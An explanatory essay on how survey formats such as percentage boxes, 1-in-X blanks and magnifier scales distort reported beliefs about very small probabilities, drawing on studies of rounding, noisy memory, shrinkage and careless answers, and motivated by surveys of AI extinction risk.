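# How survey design distorts measured beliefs about very small and very large probabilities

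## What a survey of extreme probabilities tries to measure

Researchers who study catastrophes that have never happened have no past cases to count, so they often ask people to estimate the probability that a war, a pandemic or an AI system will wipe out humanity. The answers depend on what people believe and on how the question is asked. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines about a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity soon followed. It makes a large difference whether those respondents meant one chance in twenty or meant "very unlikely" and had to enter a number.

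Figures like these spread easily. In *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, McGreevy (2026) reported one person's estimate. A week later, in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complained that such a percentage "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. That complaint is about the grounds for the belief, but even if the grounds were excellent, the number a person writes on a survey form may differ from what they think.

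### Credence, odds and orders of magnitude

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. Odds express the same credence as the chance for the claim divided by the chance against it, so a credence of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, which in base 10 is log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) for a credence p. They are 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above. Each one-unit increase multiplies the odds by ten. When a probability is close to zero, it almost equals the odds, so a one-unit increase also multiplies the probability by about ten, or one order of magnitude.

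| Credence | As a fraction | Odds, for to against | Log-odds (base 10) | Distance from the zero end of a 100 mm line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | −1.28 | 5 mm |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −3.0 | 0.1 mm |
| 0.0000067% | 1 in 15 million | 1 to about 15 million | −7.2 | 0.0000067 mm |

The bottom row is an answer from a survey in which members of the public estimated the probability of human extinction by filling in the blank in "1 in X". The probability in the top row is 750,000 times larger. Multiplying the probabilities by a world population of 8 billion gives an expected loss of 400 million lives at 5%, 8 million at 0.1%, and about 530 at 1 in 15 million.

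On a line from 0 to 100%, though, the two smaller values fall at almost the same point. If the line is 100 mm long, 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the end. A pencil mark half a millimetre wide covers everything from zero to 0.5%, so a respondent who believes the probability is 0.1% and another who believes it is 1 in 15 million will make the same mark. Their beliefs are further apart in log-odds than 5% and 95%.

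Extreme probabilities are roughly those below 1% or above 99%. The two ends are symmetric, because a credence of 99.9% that humanity survives is also a credence of 0.1% that it does not. The base-10 log-odds of these credences are +3.0 and −3.0, and their marks on a 100 mm line are 0.1 mm from opposite ends. If a format pushes small answers up, it ought to push near-certain answers down. A researcher can check this by asking half the respondents about the event and half about its absence.

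The choice of average also affects how much very small answers count. Suppose 100 people answer, with a median of 5%, and one of them lowers their answer from 0.1% to 1 in 15 million. The ordinary mean drops by a thousandth of a percentage point and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, drops by about 9%. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers really stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this would not change the median and would hardly change the mean. A distortion can shift the median only if it affects the people who answered around 5%.

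### Four steps from question to answer

Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *The psychology of survey response*, divided answering a survey question into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and mapping that judgment on to the answer scale. For the question about AI and extinction, a respondent first has to work out what it means, including whether "disempowerment" covers a world where people live comfortably but decide nothing. The respondent then recalls arguments, films, a colleague's opinion and perhaps a percentage someone else gave, and weighs these to form a judgment. That judgment may be a number or only a feeling, such as "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". Finally, the respondent has to turn it into an answer that the form allows.

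Even an easier question, such as whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks, can go wrong in many ways. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues started from this example when they set out an early version of the scheme in *Background Papers* for a seminar on surveys and cognitive science. People may misunderstand the period, remember two similar visits as one, misdate a visit, or leave one out because it embarrasses them. They may also choose an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. The four steps are therefore best read as a list of places where errors can occur. There is little direct evidence that respondents go through them in order.

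The steps also don't explain how hard people try. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still found the scheme productive but wanted to add two ideas. One is satisficing, which means thinking just enough to give an acceptable answer. The other treats the survey as a conversation, in which respondents read the researcher's choices as hints. Satisficing is a concern here. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that most people answering such surveys were probably not doing a careful risk analysis.

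The instrument is everything about the survey that the researcher controls: question wording, answer format, examples, order and instructions. It can act at any step, but the textbook chapter *Survey and Response Quality* locates most of the designer's influence at comprehension and mapping. In one of its examples, people were asked how often they feel "really irritated". Respondents reported infrequent irritation when the options ran from less than once a year to more than once a month, and more frequent irritation when the options ran from less than once a day to several times a month. People infer from the options where on the scale an ordinary answer lies, and the options may also change what they take "really irritated" to mean.

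With extreme probabilities, a percentage box or a "1 in X" blank mainly affects the mapping step. Earlier questions can affect retrieval by bringing some considerations to mind and not others. An example number, such as the chance of dying by lightning, is harder to assign to one step. It may pull the judgment towards itself, or it may affect comprehension by indicating what sort of rarity the researcher has in mind.

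### Held belief and expressed belief

An instrument effect is a change in reported answers caused by the survey instrument rather than by differences in what people believed beforehand. The instrument can change either the belief itself or only how respondents report it. For example, a respondent who holds a credence of 0.1% may write 1 because the answer box takes only whole numbers. Another, who would have said 5%, may read in the survey that lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, decide that 5% was careless, and come to believe 0.01%, which may be an improvement.

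These people look the same in a table of survey results. *Measurement*, a National Academies chapter on ageing and self-report, describes the same difficulty with age groups. A gap between old and young respondents may be a true difference, a difference in how they arrive at answers, or an unknown mixture of the two.

People may have no prior belief about very rare events for a survey to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments, describes a "Heisenberg effect" in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People mostly treat a tiny chance as zero until somebody asks them to think about it, and then they give it too much weight. On this account, the question produces the belief, so the answer may accurately report what the person thinks at that moment but be a poor guide to what they thought before being asked or will act on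 later.

Researchers can partly distinguish a format that changes people's beliefs from one that changes only how they express them by asking the same people again later in the original format. If the answers return to what they were at first, the other format had probably changed only the expression. If the answers stay as they were under the other format, the belief has probably changed, unless people are just repeating what they remember writing.

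Grace doubts that people who answer "5%" really mean something far smaller. A respondent whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. This seems right about rounding, but it is less convincing for a respondent who never had a number in mind, but judged the event "very unlikely" and then looked for a matching number on a 0 to 100 scale. Grace also points out that many people answered 10% or 50%, and that it would be odd if those were confused attempts to give tiny probabilities too. That makes it less likely that confusion alone explains the answers, though the format could still inflate low answers more than high ones.

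### Detecting distortion when nobody knows the true probability

Researchers can check survey answers about doctor's visits against medical records, but they have no such records for extinction. Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, proposed judging stated probabilities by the standards of measurement theory, like any other psychological measurement. The two main standards are reliability, whether a measurement is consistent, and validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, illustrate the difference with a metre rule that is really 99 cm long and so gives consistent but wrong readings.

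The most direct test is to ask equivalent questions and see whether the answers differ. In a split-ballot experiment, random subsets of respondents get different versions of a question. The groups should hold the same beliefs on average beforehand, so a gap too large for chance must come from the instrument. Random groups also help with noise, because the same person may answer differently on two occasions however good the wording is. The experiment cannot show which version is nearer the held belief, and both may be off. Agreement between versions does not show that either is accurate, because two questions with the same percentage box can share whatever distortion the box produces.

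Two survey formats can produce answers in the same order but at different levels. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared a 0 to 100 probability scale with two seven-point rating scales and found fairly similar results, with high correlations between them. This is decent evidence that answers keep roughly the same order whatever the format. But correlations don't measure differences in level. If everyone's answers were a thousand times smaller in one format than in another, the correlation would be perfect even though the medians would differ by a factor of a thousand.

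Answers can also break the rules of probability. If a list of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can happen together, their probabilities must add up to 100%. Similarly, extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100. Psychologists call answers that obey such rules coherent. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the future, because when one person's answers violate a rule, at least one of them must be wrong. They can't tell from this test which answer is wrong, or whether the person's belief is wrong or was misreported. Answers can also easily pass the test while misreporting a belief. For example, someone who believes extinction has a 0.1% probability could write 5% for extinction and 95% for survival.

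Group medians can break the rules even when every respondent follows them. Suppose three people are each certain of a different one of three possible outcomes. Each person is coherent, but the median for every outcome is 0%, so the medians add up to 0% instead of 100%. Means don't have this problem, because averaging coherent answers keeps the total at 100%.

Wright and colleagues argue that for events in the far future, the analyst can only ensure that people's answers are coherent, because there are no outcomes to check them against. They acknowledge that coherence is not enough, and in two earlier studies they found no relation between how coherent people's answers were and how well those answers matched events.

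A stated credence should also fit the person's other judgments and choices. Suppose a respondent puts the probability of extinction at 5% and then calls it less likely than drawing two aces in a row from a shuffled pack. The chance of two aces is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.45%, so the two answers are inconsistent, and the comparison did not use a percentage scale. Evidence like this can favour one format over another, whereas the fact that two formats produce different answers does not show which is better. The test works only if the respondent knows how rare two aces are, and most people could not calculate that in their heads.

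Behaviour is even weaker evidence. A person may sincerely believe 5% and carry on as before because there is little one person can do. Grace similarly argues that if people's real credences were far below their percentage answers, those who had thought hard about the subject should have given lower numbers, yet in the survey they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. But this argument compares different people, and those who worry about the risk are more likely to have thought about it in the first place.

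Correlations between answers given in the same format can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that participants in its 2022 tournament who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. This could equally reflect a shared pessimism or a shared habit of writing large numbers.

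The remaining test is calibration on questions that do get an answer. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Poor calibration on these questions is a reason to distrust the same person's figures, in the same format, on questions nobody can score. Good calibration is harder to generalize from. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, but they have ample data, regular feedback and constant practice in stating probabilities, and people forecasting human extinction have none of these. Exposure alone is not enough for good calibration either. Wright and colleagues cite a study of blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week but judged the frequencies of certain hands no better than lay people.

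Extreme probabilities are hard to check against outcomes. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated events and none happens, the result is what one would expect, but there would still be a 37% chance of it if the true rate were 1%, ten times higher. Ruling out rates above 1 in 15 million with the usual 95% confidence would take about 45 million forecasts of unrelated events, none of which happened.

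Calibration can still reveal an effect of format if the same people forecast the same events in two ways. Wright and colleagues report such an experiment, in which 36 students judged matters such as whether the pound would fall below a dollar in the next two months. Twenty-nine of them were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. The experiment did not test one-in-a-million events, and odds are unfamiliar to people who do not bet. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people report their beliefs more accurately as ratios than as percentages just because ratios allow smaller numbers.

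## Formal models of why small probabilities come out too large

Even if respondents know what they believe, answer honestly, and are as likely to err too high as too low, their mistakes don't cancel out in a large survey when the probabilities are near zero. Several models explain why without assuming that anybody is irrational.

### Errors near the end of the scale

Someone who believes an event has a 0.1% chance can answer at most 0.1 percentage points too low, because the scale stops at zero, but up to 99.9 points too high. Noisy answers therefore tend to average more than 0.1%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect at the other end of the scale. When the true value is 99%, answers can't be much too high but can be far too low, so the mean of many noisy answers ends up below 99%. The median stays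 at 99%, because half the errors still go each way.

For example, suppose three people all believe an event has a 0.1% chance. One reports a figure ten times too low (0.01%), one reports 0.1%, and one reports a figure ten times too high (1%). The mean of their answers is 0.37%, nearly four times what they all believe, while the median and the geometric mean are both 0.1%.

Random error can also make the same answers look too moderate or too extreme, depending on how a researcher sorts them. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both patterns in the same data. When they averaged people's answers for events of a known probability, the answers were too close to 50%. When they grouped events by the probability people had given them and counted how many were true, the answers were too far from 50%. A model in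 which people hold a true judgment and report it with random error could produce both results.

Suppose 100 people believe a probability is 0.1% and another 100 believe it is 1%, and one in ten of each group writes the other group's number by mistake. The people who believe 0.1% write 0.19% on average, which is too high. But the people who wrote 0.1% believe 0.19% on average, so their answers are too low on average. People with tiny credences may therefore overstate them on average, even though the tiny answers in the data are, if anything, too low.

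### Noise in memory

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, put the error at an earlier stage, in recall. They imagine someone who estimates how often an event happens by going through remembered episodes and counting those that contain it. Each episode carries a mark, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the person misreads any mark with a small probability d. If the event really occurs in a proportion p of the episodes, the person counts a share 1 − d of the true cases and wrongly counts a share d of the others. The expected estimate is

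p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Misreading a 1 as a 0 is as likely as the reverse, but when the event is rare there are far more 0s to misread. Take 1,000 episodes of which one contains the event, so that the true proportion p is 0.1%, and let d, the chance of misreading each episode, be 5%. On average the person correctly counts 0.95 of the one true case and mistakenly counts 49.95 of the 999 others. That makes 50.9 in 1,000, or about 5.1%, which is about 51 times the true proportion.

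| True proportion in memory | Expected estimate when d = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 15 million | 5.000006% |
| 0.1% | 5.09% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 94.91% |

The estimates for 0.1% and 99.9% are both about five points off, but they add up to exactly 100%, so a coherence test would not reveal the error.

Working backwards from a small answer is also practically impossible. If the average answer is 5%, the formula gives a true proportion of zero when d is 5% and 1.1% when d is 4%, and nobody knows d to within a percentage point for a question about extinction.

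Whether this noise moves the median depends on how many episodes people consult. Suppose the event never occurs in memory and d is again 5%. People who consult 100 episodes will mostly give answers within a few points of 5%. People who consult only ten have a 60% chance of misreading none of them, so the median answer would be 0%, though the mean would still be 5%.

Costello and Watts tested the model on Irish weather, using combinations of judgments in which the noise should cancel. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

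P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The model adds d to each of the four estimates, but two of them are subtracted, so the d terms cancel and the combination should still average zero, however inaccurate the separate estimates are. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events, such as "cloudy" and "cold", on a scale from 0 to 100. The combination averaged 0.66 points. Yet in 49% of cases people rated a pair such as "cloudy and cold" as more probable than one of its two parts, although a pair can never be more probable than either part.

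The second experiment, with 66 people and nine pairs, fits less well. The same combination averaged −3.90, and another that should also be zero, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B), averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pooled the two and got −0.01, but that figure overstates the fit because two errors of almost four points in opposite directions cancel out. The errors are still small compared with the standard deviations of the individual values, which were 28 and 30 points.

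Other combinations should leave a known amount of noise. For instance, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should leave d, while P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) should leave 2d. Costello and Watts tested four expressions of the first kind and two of the second, and the averages were close to the predicted ratio of one to two. This is the best evidence for the model, since a theory that predicts only overestimation gives no reason to expect that ratio.

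They also estimated d for each person and found that people with a higher d gave more of the impossible ratings, with a correlation of 0.57. This is weaker support than it looks, because a high answer for "A and B" raises both the estimate of d and the number of impossible ratings.

The weather experiments don't test extreme probabilities. Participants answered in whole numbers, and people in Ireland have many memories of weather to count, which they don't have for an event like human extinction. Costello and Watts intend misread memories to stand for noise from any source, so the model may still apply to questions about such events, but the weather experiments can't be used to estimate d for them.

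### Shrinkage towards a typical value

People can also have a good reason to move an answer away from zero. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, give the example of estimating what share of Americans are Cambodian American. The true figure is about 0.07%. Someone who has met hardly any Cambodian Americans might start from a very low number, but would also know that their acquaintances are a small sample and that most groups people ask about are much larger, so it is sensible to adjust upwards. Over many such questions, this adjustment reduces the total error but leads people to overestimate the smallest groups.

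Their model makes this adjustment in log-odds. If L stands for the log-odds of a proportion, then

L(answer) = γ × L(own evidence) + (1 − γ) × L(prior).

The prior is the proportion the person considers typical, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give their own evidence. Psychologists call this a linear log-odds model because plotting the answers against the true values in log-odds gives a straight line.

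With γ at one half and a prior of 50%, evidence pointing to 0.1% produces an answer of about 3.1%. With a prior of 10%, the answer is about 1%. With a prior of 0.01%, it is 0.03%, so shrinkage can also make a small probability come out too small when the person takes even smaller probabilities to be typical.

Landy and colleagues applied the model to a 2014 survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the size of groups such as immigrants, Muslims and Christians in their own country. In 95 of 98 cases the average answer was too high for a small group or too low for a large one. Answers typically differed from the truth by 17 percentage points and from the model's predictions by 6. Some improvement was guaranteed because they had fitted the model to the same data, but one this large from a single simple curve is impressive. People in every country overestimated the share of immigrants,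 in some countries by a factor of eight, yet most of these estimates were lower than the model predicts for a group of that size.

Averages over thousands of people could hide large differences between individuals, so Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *The psychophysics of society*, fitted the model separately to each of 400 Americans. Participants estimated the sizes of 24 groups, the smallest about 0.1% of the population, and could answer in decimals. On average, they overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half of the population and underestimated all 10 that made up more than half. People who knew less about politics or were worse with numbers shrank their answers more, as expected if uncertainty causes the adjustment. Because zero has no finite log-odds, Marghetis and colleagues replaced every answer of 0% with 0.1%. This makes little difference for a group of 20%,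 but for a group of 0.1% it turns an underestimate into a correct answer.

The pattern also appears for groups that people neither fear nor argue about. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same errors for the share of Americans with a valid passport or a washing machine.

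Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, object that shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. In their earlier experiments with colleagues, participants saw sets of faces of which 45% were Black and estimated the share at more than 50%. Shrinking 45% towards a prior below 50% can't produce an answer above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that people notice and remember rare things more, and so already overestimate how common they are before anyone asks for a number. They accept that shrinkage probably contributes too. For extinction, the equivalent would be a vivid scenario that comes to mind more easily than the many uneventful futures.

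Shrinkage also makes it harder to tell a distorted answer from a considered one. If an expert finds that the arguments imply a probability of 0.1%, takes into account that such arguments often turn out wrong, and settles on 1%, then 1% is the expert's credence. An analyst who adjusted it to 0.1% would discard part of the expert's judgment.

### Careless answers and wrong boxes

Some respondents answer at random or as a joke. Suppose 97% of a sample carefully answer 0.1% and 3% enter random numbers with a mean of 50%. The overall mean is 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 50%, or about 1.6%, which is sixteen times the careful answer. The median is still 0.1%. If the careful respondents disagree, the median shifts slightly, from the 50th percentile of their answers to about the 51.5th.

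About 53% of the sample would have to answer at random, spread evenly from 0 to 100%, to raise the median from 0.1% to 5%. So although carelessness is a serious problem for a published mean, it is a poor explanation for the median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

The mathematical psychologist Danielle Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, applied a cruder version of this model to a 2022 YouGov survey in which Americans estimated, on average, that 21% of adults are transgender. The true share is about 1%. Navarro simulated a population in which half the people know the right answer to every question and half pick a number at random. The simulation roughly reproduced the average estimates for 45 groups, which were too high for small groups and too low for large ones. But it would make the median answer to the transgender question 1%, and the real median was 12%. Most respondents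 must have answered well above the truth, which random guessing by half of them can't explain. Navarro presents the model as an illustration and warns that individual answers would look nothing like it.

Honest mistakes can outnumber the true cases of a rare answer. In 2014 Richman, Chattha and Earnest used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a very large American survey, to estimate how many non-citizens vote in US elections. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner (2015), in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, replied with an example of 20,000 respondents, of whom 19,500 are citizens. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong box, about 19 citizens will be recorded as non-citizens. Roughly 70% of citizens vote, so about 13 of those 19 will be recorded as non-citizen voters. The survey would then show 2.5% of non-citizens voting, even if none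 did.

Ansolabehere and colleagues tested the error explanation on people who had answered the survey in both 2010 and 2012. Among the 85 who said both times that they were not citizens, official records showed no votes in 2010. Among the 20 who called themselves citizens in 2010 and non-citizens in 2012, three had voted. These results support the error explanation but don't prove it. Finding no voters among 85 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. And if the 20 were ordinary citizens who mistakenly called themselves non-citizens in 2012, about 14 of them should have voted.

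In their reply, Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017) agreed that small error rates can bias estimates for small groups, but denied that this explained their result. *Non-Citizen Voting Revisited* (2020), an outside review, criticised both sides for not clearly explaining why they analysed some years and variables and not others.

Both sides accept the arithmetic, which also applies to questions about probability. Suppose 999 of 1,000 respondents put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, and one misreads the question as asking about survival and enters 99%. That one answer adds as much to the total as 990 of the others and roughly doubles the mean.

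### Telling the models apart

All these models predict an inflated mean for a belief of 0.1%, but their predictions differ for much smaller beliefs and for the median.

| Model, with illustrative values | Mean answer if everyone believes 0.1% | Mean answer if everyone believes 1 in 15 million | Does the median rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary error: a third ten times too low, a third right, a third ten times too high | 0.37% | 0.000025% | No |
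| Noisy memory: d = 5% | 5.09% | 5.00% | Yes, if people consult many episodes |
| Shrinkage: halfway to 50% in log-odds | 3.1% | 0.026% | Yes |
| Careless answers: 3% of the sample | 1.6% | 1.5% | Hardly |

Noisy memory and careless answers keep the mean from falling below a certain level, so beliefs that differ by a factor of 15,000 produce almost the same mean. Shrinkage brings such beliefs closer together but leaves them more than a factor of 100 apart. A survey that let people express very small numbers could in principle distinguish these cases.

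Baron and colleagues compared means with medians in forecasts of international events. Moving the mean forecast further from 50% improved its accuracy, as boundary error predicts. To their surprise, moving the median further from 50% also helped, which boundary error can't explain. They suggest that forecasters moderate their answers because they know that others have information they lack. This is a form of shrinkage that affects nearly everyone's answer.

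In other data the small probabilities are too small. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports that the most common finding for general knowledge and forecasting is that individual answers are too extreme, so events people call unlikely happen more often than they said. Sorting events by the answers people gave, as in the example of the two groups of 100, contributes to this result but may not explain all of it. The pattern also varies with difficulty, as people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Baron and colleagues later also found sets of forecasts that became more accurate when moved towards 50%.

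A blanket correction that lowers every small answer would therefore make some of them less accurate. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, show how this can happen when forecasters share a starting point other than 50%. Suppose they all start at 1%, and separate pieces of evidence raise their average to 5%. Someone with all the evidence would give a probability above 5%, but a correction that moves the average away from 50% would lower it.

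A model that predicts average answers perfectly may still be wrong about how they arise. In the noisy-memory model with d at 5%, people who believe 0.1% give a mean answer of 5.09%. The mean is also 5.09% if 10% of a sample guess at random and the rest write exactly 0.1%. These two explanations predict the same mean for any belief whenever the share of guessers is twice d. The mean is nearly the same if half the sample believe 0.1%, half believe about 10%, and all report their beliefs accurately.

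Asking the same people several times would also help distinguish these explanations. Noise would make most people's answers vary, guessing would make a few people's answers vary wildly, and shrinkage could leave every answer stable. An analyst can't tell which is happening from one expert's single answer of 5%. Marghetis and colleagues found that some people shrink their answers a lot and others hardly at all, so a correction based on the group's average could be far too large or far too small for that expert.

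## Experiments with percentages, 1-in-X questions and magnified scales

Surveys usually ask people to enter a probability as a number from 0 to 100. People choose 0, 50 and 100 far more often than the neighbouring numbers, and otherwise prefer multiples of 5 or 10. This rounding does little harm when an event is about as likely as not, but when its chance might be 0.1% or 0.001%, a respondent's preference for round numbers can affect the answer more than their belief does.

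### "Fifty-fifty" and other round answers

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty = 50%?*, had people think out loud while they answered percentage questions. People often said "fifty-fifty" to mean they were unsure, so the 50 they wrote down was not really an estimate. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, add that people tend to explain a 50% answer by saying they have no idea or that no one can know the chances. The answer is also more common among people who are less skilled with numbers. When Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked Dutch adults 18 questions about weather, flu, heart disease and death, those who typed their answers into a blank entered 50 for 13% of the questions on average.

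Answers of 50 that mean "I don't know" raise a mean far more than a median, as careless answers do. If 13% of a sample wrote 50 for this reason and everyone else wrote 0.1%, the mean would be 6.6%. Such answers also slightly weaken Grace's argument about the AI researchers who answered 50%, since some of those researchers may not have been expressing a probability.

People also round their answers. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, used each person's answers to many questions to infer how coarsely that person rounds. If someone answers only in multiples of ten, an answer of 30 probably means "somewhere between 25 and 35", so Manski and Molinari treat it as a range.

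Rounding alone makes answers too small for probabilities near zero, because 0.1% rounds to 0. Answers are too large when people also refuse to write 0, perhaps because it would mean the event is impossible.

| Respondent's habit | Answer if they believe 0.1% | Answer if they believe 1 in 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Uses as many decimals as needed | 0.1% | 0.0000067% |
| Rounds to whole numbers | 0% | 0% |
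| Uses whole numbers but avoids 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Uses multiples of five but avoids 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Writes 50 for "I don't know" | 50% | 50% |

The fourth row may answer Grace's question of why anyone with a tiny credence would enter 5, though it requires two habits at once and so is unlikely to describe most respondents. In every row except the first, two beliefs that differ by a factor of 15,000 produce the same answer, and few people seem to answer as in the first row. When Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked how likely it was to be very cloudy the next day, only two of about 1,800 people typed a decimal. People don't need decimals for a question about clouds, though, so they may use them more often for rare events.

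### Scales that enlarge the low end

*A new scale for assessing perceptions of chance* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2000) presents a magnifier scale that leaves more room for small answers. The scale is a line from 0 to 100% with a magnifying glass over the part between 0 and 1%. The magnified part is logarithmic, so each factor of ten takes up the same length.

They compared it with three other formats: a plain line labelled with numbers, a plain line labelled with words, and a "1 in X" blank. In all four formats, 100 veterans and family members and 107 university faculty and students each estimated the chances of the same six events, then did so again about two weeks later.

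The median estimate of the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on a plain line and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. On a line 100 mm long, 1% is one millimetre from the end, so many people may have been trying to mark as close to zero as they could without touching it. The lower answer is clearly nearer the truth, because if one parent in a hundred had sextuplets, most people would know such a family. Even 1 in 100,000 is probably too high. The magnifier made no difference to the answers for a common event, catching a cold in the next year.

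Woloshin and colleagues tested validity by asking people to rank the six events directly, then comparing that ranking with the order implied by their answers in each format. For the magnifier scale, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Answers given on that scale two weeks apart had a modest correlation of 0.55. The plain lines did about as well on both tests. The 1-in-X format did worse than the other three on every measure, including missing or incorrect answers. Only 2% of magnifier answers were missing or incorrect, and 65% of people found that scale easy to use.

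These correlations don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. People ranked events as well with the plain lines as with the magnifier, but their median estimate for sextuplets on the plain lines was at least a thousand times too high.

The 1-in-X format is difficult partly because a larger number stands for a smaller chance. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, warn that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes this mistake might fill in "1 in 10" for something they consider very unlikely.

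The 1-in-X format also can't express most high probabilities. If X must be a whole number, the largest possible answers are 100%, 50% and 33%, so a person who thinks they have a 70% chance of catching a cold can't report it accurately. Woloshin and colleagues included common events in their list, so the format's poor result may be partly due to questions it doesn't suit. For rare events, the problem is that the format allows an unlimited number of answers below 1%, whereas a whole-number percentage box allows only zero.

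A logarithmic scale gives people more room, but it can never reach zero, so the researcher has to decide where it stops. If the enlarged section runs from 1% down to 1 in a million, its midpoint is 1 in 10,000. Extending it to 1 in 100 million moves the midpoint to 1 in 100,000. A respondent who has no number in mind and marks the middle to mean "fairly rare" will therefore give a probability ten times smaller on the longer scale.

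The enlarged section may also attract answers that belong elsewhere on the scale. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) tested this in three studies, reported in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*. In the largest, 463 undergraduates rated the risk of common and rare health events, using either the magnifier scale or a standard one. Half also saw numerical information about the risks. Among those who did not, the magnifier lowered answers for the rare events, as its designers intended, but also for events with a probability above 1%. The choice of scale made no difference among those who saw the information.

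A second study, with 105 undergraduates, again found lower answers for the more common events. A third found the same among 222 patients with high blood pressure at a Philadelphia veterans' hospital, who judged their own chances of a heart attack and a stroke. These patients had good reason to take the question seriously, and heart attacks are not rare among them. Gurmankin and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use the magnifier scale for high-probability events.

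This conflicts with the unchanged answers for colds. People may ignore the magnifying glass for colds because they are fairly sure they might catch one and look for their answer at the upper end of the line. A person who has no idea of their chance of a stroke may take the enlarged section as a hint that small answers are normal. Woloshin and colleagues' participants also used all four formats and may have tried to keep their answers consistent, whereas Gurmankin and colleagues' participants used only one. The result with risk information supports the idea of a hint, because people who had a figure to rely on didn't need a hint, but nobody can give respondents such a figure for human extinction.

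In a study of swine flu, *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, 2011) first showed everyone a plain line. Only people who answered between 0 and 1% then saw an enlarged version of that range, so it could not attract anyone who would otherwise have said 10%. Fewer people answered exactly zero, and the finer answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour. This is good evidence that at least some people who would mark "about zero" on an ordinary scale hold different beliefs from one another. The method can't help with someone who believes the chance is 0.01% but marks 5% on the plain line, because that person never sees the enlarged range.

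### A large comparison in the Netherlands

Most of these studies were small, but Bruine de Bruin and Carman surveyed 5,366 people from a panel that represents the Dutch population. They randomly assigned each person one of three formats. About 1,800 people typed their answers into a blank, and about as many clicked on a plain line from 0 to 100%. The rest used a line on which each click opened an enlarged view of the half percentage point on either side. This magnifier could enlarge any part of the line, unlike the one used by Woloshin and colleagues. It recorded answers to two decimal places, so the smallest possible answer above zero was 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

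With the blank, 31% of answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with 5% for either line. Part of this difference is artificial, because a click rarely lands on exactly 50.00%. But when Bruine de Bruin and Carman rounded all answers to whole numbers, the lines still produced fewer of these answers, with 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier, compared with 32% for the blank. The lines helped people with weaker number skills most.

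Fewer zeros did not mean lower answers for rare events. When people judged their chance of catching flu that winter and dying of it without a flu shot, the mean answer was 11.8% with the blank, 14.0% with the plain line and 13.8% with the magnifier. All three means are far above the real risk, even though many people gave very low answers.

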